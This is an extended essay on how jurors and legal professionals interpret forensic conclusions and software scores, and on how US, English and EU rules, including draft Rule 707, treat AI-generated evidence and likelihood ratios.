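*Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) reports an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation on what makes forensic evidence seem strong. The examiner's background and experience had a strong and consistent effect. Whether anyone had scientifically tested the method had a small effect online and none in the simulation, and the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Jurors may therefore give a laboratory little credit for carefully validating its software, but they may also be less impressed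 by a machine than people tend to fear.

Blind proficiency testing, in which examiners don't know which cases are tests, is a better measure of an examiner than years of service. *Mock Juror Perceptions of Forensics* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020), a presentation of two further studies, concludes that telling jurors about such a programme does not prejudice them. Laboratories therefore have one less reason not to adopt blind testing.

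### Cross-examination and defence experts

Cross-examination did not consistently help people discount the examiner's testimony in the second of the 2020 firearms experiments, although courts usually expect it to expose an expert's overstatements. The 1,260 participants read the same case with one of three conclusions, and some also read a cross-examination of the examiner.

An opposing expert seems to do better. *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, by Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, studied two kinds of defence witness, a firearms examiner who reached a different conclusion and a research scientist who explained the limits of the method. According to Pompedda and colleagues, defence testimony that challenged the prosecution's conclusion and set out the scientific limitations reduced guilty verdicts and made the ballistic analysis seem less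 reliable.

Pompedda and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Austin and Kovera, in which scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors spot a flaw such as a missing control group. So the content of the questions probably matters more than the mere fact of cross-examination. But this kind of cross-examination is expensive, and a defendant who can't pay for an expert may have to rely on a lawyer who has never seen a validation study.

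### An algorithm's score beside the examiner's opinion

Rogers and Vanderplas ran the most relevant experiment on software. Their 569 participants read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only link to the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car. The examiner reported an identification, an inconclusive result or an elimination. Some participants also read about the bullet-matching algorithm, including testimony from one of its developers, and some saw photographs and charts. Each of the twelve versions of the trial had between 32 and 55 readers.

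In the identification version with the algorithm, the examiner said that the software had given the two bullets a match score of 0.989. The researchers had worried that people would take this for a 98.9% probability that the gun, or even Cole, was involved, but they found no sign of it. Participants' probability estimates did not cluster around the score, and those who heard about the algorithm gave much the same estimates as those who didn't.

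The examiner's conclusion, by contrast, made a large difference to verdicts. After an identification, 62% of participants voted to convict, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after an elimination. Some participants also treated the source of the bullet and Cole's guilt as separate questions. Those who heard an identification but would not convict put the probability that the gun had fired the shot at 76% on average, and the probability that Cole had committed the robbery at 60%.

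Ratings of the evidence were too high to be informative. Across all twelve versions, 89% of participants called the examiner's comparison "moderately" or "extremely" reliable, and 94% gave the examiner one of the top two ratings for credibility. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression. When nearly everyone already chooses the top ratings, an algorithm can't raise the ratings much. For future versions, they propose challenging the examiner more strongly with error rates, instructions from the judge and examples of wrongful convictions.

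The probabilities had more room to change, but the algorithm barely affected them either. This is mildly reassuring about double counting, because participants did not appear to treat the score as a second, independent finding. However, they may not have understood the score. Of the 259 people who read about both methods, 81% rated their understanding of the examiner's comparison 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but only 61% did so for the algorithm.

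The score also agreed with the examiner in every version. Courts would learn more from a study in which the examiner says "identification" and the software returns 0.34, because jurors would then have to decide which to rely on.

Few experiments have tested how people respond to expert testimony that involves AI. *Hypothetical Courtroom* varied the expert's use of AI in a mock trial, along with the expert's gender and the type of scientific evidence, but the case concerned a psychopathic defendant, not whether two items had the same source. No one seems to have tested whether verdicts differ when the same calibrated ratio comes from a neural network rather than a human examiner.

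Pompedda and colleagues instead used a language model as the juror. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the firearms case from the 2020 experiments, with and without cross-examination. In half of the runs, they also gave it the PCAST report, which criticises firearms comparison. They ran each of the 28 combinations of conditions 200 times, and the model convicted in 9.4% of the 5,600 runs. Unlike the human participants, it rated guilt lower after cross-examination. It was also more sceptical of a match when it had the PCAST report.

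The researchers see advantages over human jurors and suggest that such systems could support legal decisions. But a low conviction rate isn't evidence of good judgement, and a model given a critique of firearms comparison would be expected to give the method less weight. The 5,600 answers also came from one model, so they aren't 5,600 independent opinions. Researchers can't use a model like this in place of people to test courtroom wording, because cross-examination changed the model's answers but not people's.

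### How professionals read the same report

Judges, lawyers and detectives read forensic reports as part of their work, so they might interpret them better than the public does. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students*, van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues (2023) tested 96 students and 269 Dutch professionals, who were crime scene investigators, detectives, prosecutors, criminal lawyers and judges.

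Each participant read three one-page fingerprint reports that were identical except for the conclusion. One gave a categorical conclusion, one a phrase from a verbal scale and one a likelihood ratio. The strong versions were "individualisation", "extremely strong" support and a ratio of 5 million. The weak versions were "cannot rule out", "moderate" support and a ratio of 50. Participants answered nine questions about what the report meant. The table shows how often professionals and students together gave the answer the researchers counted as correct.

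| Statement about the report | Correct answer | Categorical | Phrase | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: the mark cannot be anyone else's | No | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Weak: the result is evidence against the suspect | Yes | 25% | 68% | 79% |
| Strong: there is more than a 50% chance that the mark is the suspect's | No | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Weak: there is more than a 50% chance that the mark is the suspect's | No | 60% | 31% | 42% |

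The categorical wording led some readers to overestimate the evidence and others to underestimate it. "Individualisation" made nearly a third of readers think the examiner had ruled out everyone else, about twice as many as with the other two formats. "Cannot rule out" made most readers think the report contained no evidence against the suspect, although the researchers treated it as equivalent to a ratio of 50.

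I would not blame the readers for all of this.

"Individualisation" means that the mark has only one possible source, so people who took it that way understood the word correctly, and the examiner had overstated the evidence. "Cannot rule out" covers a wide range of evidential strengths, so readers could not infer a figure of 50 from the phrase alone.

The weak reports are the better test for the question about a 50% chance. "No" counts as correct because "yes" is the prosecutor's fallacy, but with a likelihood ratio of 5 million, "yes" is nearly always true in practice. Even if any of 500,000 other people could have left the mark, the posterior odds would be 10 to 1 that the suspect left it. With a ratio of 50, "yes" is true only if the prior odds are better than 1 to 50, which readers can't tell from the report. Among readers of weak reports that included the number, 58% still got the question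 wrong.

Professionals and students both averaged 6.2 correct answers out of 9. Among the professionals, lawyers and judges averaged 6.7, while detectives and crime scene investigators averaged 5.8. Most of that gap came from questions about uncertainty, which the legal professionals answered correctly 82% of the time and the investigators 66%. Among students, future investigators did slightly better than law students. Van Straalen and her co-authors suggest that Dutch lawyers and judges can take refresher courses throughout their careers, while investigators usually train only at the start.

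However, neither reading more reports nor taking courses had a measurable effect on the scores. Judges and detectives rarely find out whether they have misread a report, so they can repeat the same mistake for years. The only factor associated with better scores was knowing that a fingerprint examiner can't be 100% certain of a print's source. Only 52% of the professionals who answered a question about this got it right.

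Earlier Dutch research by de Keijser and Elffers also found that professionals have trouble with forensic conclusions. Van Straalen and colleagues cite work by de Keijser's group in which legal professionals committed the prosecutor's fallacy more often than investigators did. In the van Straalen study, legal professionals were slightly better at avoiding it, so it remains unsettled which profession is more prone to it.

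### Feeling sure and being right

The Dutch participants also rated how well they had understood each conclusion, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.1, although they had answered almost a third of the factual questions incorrectly. Their confidence was also highest in the wrong place:

| Report | Own rating of understanding (out of 5) | Correct answers (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong conclusion | 4.3 | 5.9 |
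| Weak conclusion | 3.9 | 6.5 |

Participants rated the three formats as equally easy to understand, but made the most mistakes with the categorical one. Legal professionals and investigators gave themselves similar ratings, although their scores differed. A categorical conclusion seems to make people feel there is nothing more to understand.

Thompson and Newman's mock jurors were just as confident, even when they accepted contradictory fallacies. A judge therefore learns little by asking jurors whether they understood an expert, as does a laboratory by asking judges whether its reports are clear. A laboratory could instead test readers' understanding with a sample report and a few questions like those in the Dutch study.

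These were tests of comprehension, and a judge who misreads a sentence in a questionnaire might still reach the right decision after hearing the expert and both sides. Van Straalen and colleagues cite one study of judgements in a trial, by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, in which the type of conclusion influenced novices but not professionals. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the professionals gave the evidence its correct weight.

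### How judges handle stated certainty

Judges' beliefs about wording matter both for their own decisions and for what they let jurors hear. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed 15 people with prominent roles in US forensic science and law: three each of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, laboratory managers and academics. The group is too small and too expert to be representative. Most trial judges, for example, have never sat on a forensic science committee.

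Rogers and Vanderplas report that some interviewees worried that jurors would misinterpret probabilities, and some thought that combining probabilities with "match" language might work better than using either alone. The firearms experiments suggest a problem with combining them: if jurors respond the same way to every version of a match, those who hear "a match, with a likelihood ratio of 200" may largely ignore the ratio. Nobody appears to have tested this with a ratio from software.

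In a survey that Swofford and Champod cite, fingerprint examiners' most common objections to probabilistic reporting were that jurors might not understand it and that defence lawyers might use it to "create reasonable doubt". The first concern is fair, but the second isn't a reason to withhold the uncertainty, because a jury is supposed to acquit if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt. About a third of the examiners who reported categorically were open to switching to probabilistic reporting.

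Some courts have objected to the strongest claims of certainty. In *Commonwealth v. Pytou Heang* (2011), the highest court in Massachusetts said firearms examiners should avoid phrases such as "practical impossibility" and "absolute certainty". Avoiding these phrases removes an indefensible claim, but the 2020 experiments suggest it may not change many verdicts if the examiner can still declare a match.

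In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal objected to a graded conclusion. An expert had reported a "moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that the defendant's trainers had left marks at the scene of a murder. The expert had based this phrase on a likelihood ratio but had not disclosed the calculation in the report. The court quashed the conviction. It criticised the lack of disclosure and the quality of the data, and held that experts should not use such formulas for shoe marks. It accepted them for DNA, and possibly for other fields with a firm statistical basis.

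The court was right to object to a hidden calculation, but the defence can't check the estimates behind an opinion based on experience. Once the expert's figures were disclosed, the defence could challenge each one.

Canadian courts have been much less demanding of categorical firearms testimony. Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, argues that they have admitted it for nearly a century largely on examiners' own claims of reliability. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026), she writes that examiners routinely testify in "categorical and highly certain terms" without adequately disclosing the technique's limits. She also argues that the existing studies have flaws that may cause them to underestimate error rates.

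Gordon told The Canadian Press, in *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (2026), that courts and lawyers tend to assume such techniques work. She said most forensic methods came from police departments, and researchers began to test them seriously only in the last 10 to 20 years. Like the Dutch professionals, a judge who has admitted firearms identifications for decades has seldom received feedback on whether they were correct.

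The English and Canadian approaches oddly place a heavier burden on opinions that come with figures. A court rejected the figures behind a graded opinion about a shoe mark as inadequate, yet courts admit categorical opinions about bullets that often have no figures behind them. This gives examiners who want to avoid difficult questions an incentive to sound certain.

Gordon wants Canadian judges to scrutinise firearms evidence more rigorously before admitting it, and to limit examiners' wording to what the research supports. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that stricter scrutiny would matter more, because about the same number of jurors convict whatever words an examiner uses to say that the bullet came from the defendant's gun.

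## What do court rules and forensic standards require?

Court rules mostly determine whether a fact-finder hears a conclusion, while forensic standards govern how a laboratory reaches and words it. None of the main rules and standards in the US and Europe explicitly requires anyone to calibrate a tool before a court hears its likelihood ratio. Most still allow categorical conclusions, under conditions that range from strict to very loose.

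| Rule or standard | Status | Categorical conclusions | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Rule 702 | Binding in federal courts | Permits them if the method can reliably support them | No explicit demand |
| Draft US Rule 707 | Not in force | Same test as Rule 702 | No explicit demand, but the judge considers validation |
| Draft US Rule 901(c) | Not in force | No limit on an expert's wording | No demand |
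| US Justice Department uniform language | Binding on the department's own examiners | Permits them, but bans certain phrases | No demand |
| ISO 21043, parts 4 and 5 | Voluntary unless a law or accreditor adopts it | Permits them only if the examiner judges the findings impossible under the alternative | No explicit demand |
| ENFSI guideline | Guidance for European laboratories | Leaves them outside its scope | No demand |
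| Forensic Science Regulator's Code | Statutory in England and Wales | Permits them | Demands validation, but not calibration by name |
| EU AI Act | Relevant duties start on 2 December 2027 | No rule | Demands declared accuracy, but not calibration by name |

### Rule 702 and overstated conclusions

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses in US federal courts. Their testimony must help the fact-finder, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges the task of checking these requirements before the jury hears the expert.

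Under an amendment to the rule that took effect in December 2023, the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, so weak testimony went to the jury anyway.

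The other change concerns overstatement. The rule used to require that the expert had reliably applied the method, and it now requires that the expert's *opinion* reflect a reliable application. Suppose the shoe examiner follows a sound procedure, finds a likelihood ratio of about 200, and reports an identification. Under the old wording, a judge could be satisfied that the examiner had worked carefully. The judge must now also consider whether that work supports the word "identification", which a ratio of 200 doesn't do without favourable prior odds.

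In its note to the amendment, the committee advises forensic comparison experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. Neither the rule nor the note forbids categorical conclusions.

In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland applied such a limit to firearms evidence. The court ruled under Maryland's own version of Rule 702, a few months before the federal amendment took effect, but it considered the same question of whether a method supports the conclusion drawn from it. A firearms examiner had testified, without qualification, that bullets from a murder scene came from a gun that Abruquah had acknowledged was his. The court held, by four votes to three, that the trial judge should not have allowed this testimony. The studies of firearms examination could support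 testimony that the marks on the bullets were "consistent or inconsistent" with those on bullets from the gun, but not an unqualified statement that the gun had fired them. The court ordered a new trial.

The majority was right about the gap, but "consistent with", the wording it still allowed, is a poor substitute. Mock jurors treated that vague phrase just like an identification, and it does not indicate how strong the evidence is. The examiner could instead have testified about how often examiners in a suitable test reported the same result for bullets from the same gun and for bullets from different guns, which the studies can support.

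### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to software when an expert relies on it, but it doesn't clearly apply when nobody with expertise testifies. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. A party can also authenticate computer output with a written certificate under Rule 902(13). The certificate establishes that the output came from the system, but not that the system is reliable.

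The committee considered amending Rule 702 to close this gap, but it had only just amended that rule and thought a section on machines would be too specific for it. It instead drafted a separate Rule 707. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with only the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The judiciary opened it for public comment that August. Nobody had commented by early November, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) later received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings.

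LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics wanted to wait for a problem to appear. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

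The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because parties could take a rule about evidence without an expert to mean that they don't need one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right that rejecting the rule would not make anyone bring an expert. But the first draft of the rule didn't require one either, and the committee revised it so that it did.

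In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but held it back. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above it, suggested having technology experts and lawyers examine the draft, and the members decided to do this at their autumn meeting. The review was meant to improve the draft and help decide whether the rule was needed. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) called this a dramatic delay. A revised rule would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away at the earliest.

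Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are still drafts, and neither is in force. The committee scheduled its discussion of them for 15 October 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the discussion was meant to decide whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts. The public accounts don't establish that the meeting settled anything about Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

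### What the redraft would demand

The redrafted Rule 707 keeps Rule 702's four requirements and makes three main changes. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Finally, the rule would cover "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, as most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

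The new definition might be too narrow for forensic work. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a lawyer could argue that a DNA program's likelihood ratio is none of these. Roth's suggested wording, "computer-generated conclusions", would avoid that argument. It also fits the risk better, because a jury can't question either an old-fashioned statistical model or a neural network.

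The draft note lists matters for the judge to consider:

- whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it, for example through research licences
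- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why the system works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose

Geradts's face comparisons show why the first two questions matter, since the results depended on both ancestry and image quality. The third would be hard to answer satisfactorily for a chatbot that gives a different answer each time. Asking about access would help defendants who can't get a licence to test a commercial DNA program.

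The committee also says a judge should usually find that a system nobody can explain hasn't been shown to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing how the system's developers trained it and showing, through validation studies for example, that it has a low error rate. That seems sensible, because developers can measure how often a neural network gives the faces of two different people a score of 0.98 or higher, even though nobody can fully explain why it gives a particular pair that score.

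However, a low error rate is not enough to justify a reported strength of support. Suppose a program gives a likelihood ratio above 1 to almost every same-source pair and below 1 to almost every different-source pair, and then a faulty update squares every ratio. Each ratio stays on the same side of 1, so the error rate does not change, but a ratio of 200 becomes 40,000, which raises it from "moderately strong support" to "very strong support" on the ENFSI scale. A judge who asked only about error rates would miss the fault. A judge could still ask for calibration results under the general requirement of reliable application, and the note would be better if it listed them.

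If the output is admitted, the note recommends that the judge consider instructing the jury that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and isn't reliable just because a machine produced it. The committee gives this advice because nobody can cross-examine a machine. The instruction is harmless, but a general reminder that machines can err seems unlikely to affect verdicts more than an instruction that gives jurors an error rate. In the robbery experiment described earlier, an instruction of that kind did not lower convictions when the fingerprint expert reported a likelihood ratio.

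Rule 707 would also not cover many of the cases in which software matters most. If an examiner testifies after seeing a software score, Rule 702 governs the testimony. If the police use a face search to find a suspect and the prosecution presents only an eyewitness, neither rule requires anyone to show that the search was reliable, because nobody has offered its output as evidence.

### A deepfake rule held in reserve

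Courts ordinarily apply a low standard to whether a video is genuine. The party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what that party says it is, and a witness who recognises the scene will usually do. Draft Rule 901(c) would add a stricter procedure in two steps:

1. The party that calls the item a deepfake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. A bare accusation isn't enough.
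2. The party offering the item must then show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

At the second step, testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would not usually be enough, because a good fake can fool even someone who knows the place or person well. The procedure would also cover items that courts normally accept without a witness, such as newspapers. The party alleging fabrication would have to give notice before trial unless the judge excused it.

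Both steps depend on the probability of a proposition, which a detector can't supply alone. Suppose a detector's "fake" result has a likelihood ratio of 15, and the judge thinks that 1 in 100 videos of this kind is fabricated. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the result raises the probability of a fake to only about 13%. A finding of fabrication would be hard to justify on that basis. If a credible witness has testified that the filmed conversation never took place, and this has already made the odds even, the same result raises the probability to 94%. An expert who testifies about a detector should therefore report the likelihood ratio and let the judge, who has the other evidence, decide whether fabrication is more likely than not.

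The committee has decided not to propose the rule for now because courts have rarely dealt with deepfake claims. In a survey of 931 federal judges, only 15 (1.6%) reported having done so. That count can't include fakes that nobody noticed, and it could be out of date within a year or two. Since making a rule takes years, the committee is keeping a finished draft ready. That's a reasonable compromise, although adoption would still be delayed if the draft must go through public comment.

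The draft doesn't try to solve the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. The committee thinks existing rules can handle it, because judges can already exclude distracting evidence and stop lawyers from making accusations with no basis. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

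### The Justice Department's uniform language

The US Department of Justice tells its own examiners, including those at the FBI, what they may write in reports and say in court. It publishes a separate document for each discipline. For fingerprints and firearms, the permitted conclusions are still categorical: source identification, source exclusion and inconclusive. The limits lie in what an examiner may add. An examiner must not:

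- claim to have excluded all other sources, or use the word "individualisation"
- claim absolute certainty, infallibility or a zero error rate
- cite the number of examinations performed in a career as a measure of accuracy
- use the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", unless a judge or the law requires it
- give a numerical probability that isn't based on relevant and appropriate data

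The last rule is sound but one-sided. As in the English and Canadian rulings, a number needs data behind it but an identification doesn't.

The department also describes a fingerprint identification as an opinion that the features give "extremely strong support" to a common source. On the ENFSI scale, that phrase means a likelihood ratio of at least a million, well above Busey and Coon's estimates for even the strongest pairs. The department hasn't tied its phrase to ENFSI's numbers, so its wording doesn't directly contradict those estimates, but a reader who knows the ENFSI scale would think the evidence is much stronger than they suggest.

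For DNA mixtures, by contrast, the department requires a likelihood ratio and provides a verbal scale that differs from ENFSI's. The department describes a ratio of 200 as "moderate support" and one of 50,000 as "strong", while ENFSI describes them as "moderately strong" and "very strong". An expert who uses one of these phrases should therefore name the scale and give the ratio.

These documents don't bind state and local laboratories, which do most US forensic work, though some have adopted similar wording.

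### ISO 21043 and the ENFSI guideline

ISO 21043 is an international standard that covers forensic science from the crime scene to the courtroom. Its parts on interpretation (Part 4) and reporting, including testimony (Part 5), came out in 2025. Part 4 bases evaluation on how probable the findings are under each of the competing propositions. It therefore treats a statement of how strongly the findings support one proposition over another as the normal result of a comparison, and a categorical opinion as the exception.

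Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that examiners can almost never know that their findings would be impossible if the alternative explanation were true. If they are right, the standard comes close to banning identifications. But the standard leaves it to the examiner to judge whether the findings would be impossible. An examiner trained to believe that every gun leaves unique marks could sincerely conclude that no other gun could have made the marks, report an identification, and claim to comply. To prevent this, an accreditor could ask for the evidence behind each judgement of impossibility.

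Part 4 allows examiners to use either a statistical model or their own trained judgement, so it doesn't require every likelihood ratio to come from a calibrated system. Morrison and others who favour measurement and statistical models think the right way to apply the standard is to calibrate and validate systems under casework conditions. A laboratory that relies on judgement can disagree and still claim to conform to the standard.

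Under the four principles of the ENFSI guideline, a report should be balanced (it considers at least two propositions), logical (it gives the probability of the findings, not of the propositions), robust (it can withstand scrutiny and cross-examination) and transparent (someone else can follow how the examiner reached the result). The guideline doesn't cover categorical identifications, but it doesn't forbid them. It also doesn't require calibration, because it accepts probabilities estimated by judgement. The robustness principle comes closest to requiring it, since an examiner whose estimates have never been tested against known answers would struggle to defend them under informed questioning.

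### England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator in England and Wales has had legal powers since the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, and its statutory Code of Practice came into force in October 2023. If a laboratory breaches the Code, a court may take the breach into account, but the laboratory's evidence doesn't automatically become inadmissible.

The Code's main requirement for software is validation. Before using a method in casework, the laboratory must specify what its users need from it, set acceptance criteria, test the method against them and document the results. Validation covers the entire method, including the people who operate the software, which is useful when an examiner's opinion depends partly on a score. It can also cover calibration, because a laboratory that specifies accurate likelihood ratios must test whether they are accurate. But the laboratory writes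 the specification, and it could instead require only that the software rank true matches highly. As with the US standard for DNA software, the laboratory could then formally comply without learning when the software's numbers are misleading.

In England and Wales, the regulator advocates likelihood ratios, and its 2021 guidance uses them as the framework for graded opinions. But fingerprint examination, a major discipline, mostly works without them, and examiners can still report that they have "identified" a print.

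The practice directions for English criminal courts invite judges to consider the quality of the data behind an expert's opinion and whether the opinion properly accounts for the margin of uncertainty in any method used. A judge could therefore ask about calibration but doesn't have to. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. For forensic software, this means the party challenging the output must first produce evidence of a fault, even though it is the party least likely to have access to the program. Rule 707 would instead put the burden on the party that offers the output.

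### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates products and their use, and leaves the admissibility of evidence to national courts. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions. A deepfake detector that police use to authenticate a video fits that description well. Separate entries cover remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by searching a face database, and systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law.

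The EU postponed the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Developers will then have to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which measures were used. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias.

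None of this prescribes the form of a conclusion. A detector could comply whether it displayed "fake", "97%" or a likelihood ratio. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't mention calibration, so a developer could declare an AUC, which measures only discrimination. Any requirement to report Cllr or a similar measure would have to come from national courts or technical standards.

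The Act's rules on face searches are more specific. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a search of recorded images. As a general rule, two competent people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement where they consider this disproportionate. The Act doesn't require the two people to record an opinion before seeing the software's result, so both may repeat its error.

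The Act also covers forensic software unevenly. It applies to systems that infer how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it's unclear whether every statistical program for DNA or glass qualifies. The entry on evaluating evidence covers tools used by or for law enforcement, so those duties might not apply to a detector that a defence expert or civil litigant uses to challenge the same video.

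## How should a machine's result be worded for a court?

A laboratory with a sound likelihood ratio still has to word it for a judge or juror. In the earlier face comparison, software compared a still from a shop's camera with a police photograph of the defendant, and the score corresponded to a ratio of 200. Suppose the laboratory had tested the program on men of about the right age and on stills from similar cameras. Five ways of wording the result have serious advocates. The most informative report would give the number, the test counts behind it and a short table of odds. A verbal phrase can accompany the number but shouldn't replace it.

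### A number with both propositions

> "A score like this is about 200 times more probable if the man in the video is the defendant than if he is another man of similar age from this area."

Of the five wordings, this one follows most directly from what the software calculates. The laboratory must show that the software is calibrated on similar images. Morrison and colleagues think experts should routinely outline how the software works, describe the tests and show that the test results support the particular ratio they give.

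A reader who overlooks the "if" will commit the prosecutor's fallacy and think the man is 200 times more likely to be the defendant than someone else. The expert can add, "This is not the probability that he is the defendant, which also depends on the other evidence." In experiments, though, people more often gave the ratio too little weight. No format has clearly solved that problem. Morrison and colleagues prefer numbers on theoretical grounds, because a phrase such as "strong support" has no definite meaning until a scale ties it to numbers.

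### A phrase with its whole scale

> "The comparison provides moderately strong support for the proposition that the man is the defendant, relative to the proposition that he is another man. The levels on our scale are no support (below 2), weak (2 to 10), moderate (10 to 100), moderately strong (100 to 1,000), strong (1,000 to 10,000), very strong (10,000 to 1 million) and extremely strong (1 million and above)."

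A phrase such as "moderately strong" comes from the likelihood ratio, so it needs the same kind of validation. But the ratio only has to fall in the right range, which suits a laboratory that can't tell a ratio of 200 from one of 400. Laboratories use different scales, so readers have to guess what the phrase means unless they are given the scale. Even with the scale, a juror might notice that "moderately strong" is the fourth of seven steps and take it to mean a probability of about half.

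ISO 21043-5 recommends showing the whole scale, though some forensic scientists object. Printing the scale made people less likely to mistake weak support for evidence of innocence, as described earlier. In a 2016 experiment that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, people who saw both the number and the scale gave the evidence the right weight to the nearest power of ten. But the experimenters used different answer scales before and after people saw the evidence, and the reviewers couldn't work out how the result was calculated.

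### A match with error rates

> "The software reported a match. In tests on similar images, it reported a match for 80% of pairs showing the same man and 1% of pairs showing different men."

These figures are invented, but a laboratory can obtain real ones fairly easily by running the program at a fixed threshold and counting. A defence expert can repeat the count. But this wording has the cliff edge described earlier. Every match gets the same ratio of 80, so the court hears less than half the strength the software calculated for this pair.

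Jurors may also take the 1% as the chance that this match is wrong. If the prior odds were 1 to 10,000, that chance would be about 99%.

Morrison and colleagues object that error rates can't measure the performance of a system that reports likelihood ratios, because such a system doesn't make decisions. This wording is therefore best kept for examiners and programs that produce only a decision. In those cases, it is much better than the word "match" alone.

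### The tool's record

> "The software gave a score like this one to 400 of every 1,000 pairs of pictures of the same man, and to 2 of every 1,000 pairs of pictures of different men."

This adapts the track records that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend. One of their examples is a 2011 test of fingerprint examiners:

| | Examiner said "match" | Examiner said "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 409 | 35 |
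| Different sources | 3 | 441 |

A "match" was about 136 times as common for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. Only 3 of the 412 "match" answers were wrong, but a match in court would be more than 99% certain only if half of all pairs in casework came from the same source, as in the test. If the prior odds were 1 to 10,000, the probability that a matching pair came from the same source would be about 1.3%.

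Raw counts can make evidence look weaker than it is. The face program's developers found 400 same-source and 200 different-source pairs with scores like this one, which makes the evidence appear to favor a same-source conclusion by only 2 to 1. The report should give each count as a rate per 1,000 pairs of that kind tested, because the developers may have tested more pairs of one kind than the other.

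In Ribeiro's experiments, people's judgements followed the track record more closely than they followed the likelihood ratio. She and her colleagues also argue that very large ratios are pointless when human error is far more probable than a chance match. In 2011 British police charged Adam Scott with a rape in Manchester after a private laboratory matched his DNA to the victim's sample. His phone records put him in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometres away. He spent five months in prison before investigators found that laboratory staff had contaminated the sample. A track record can reflect the risk of such errors only if the test covers the laboratory's whole process, not just how the software performs on clean image files.

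### A table of odds

| Odds before the face comparison | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 1 to 100 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |

The table shows how a ratio of 200 changes each starting point, and the court decides which starting point to use. The table needs the same validation as the ratio. Jurors could take the middle row as the expert's advice, or choose a row with a high starting point because the face comparison impressed them, which would count the comparison twice.

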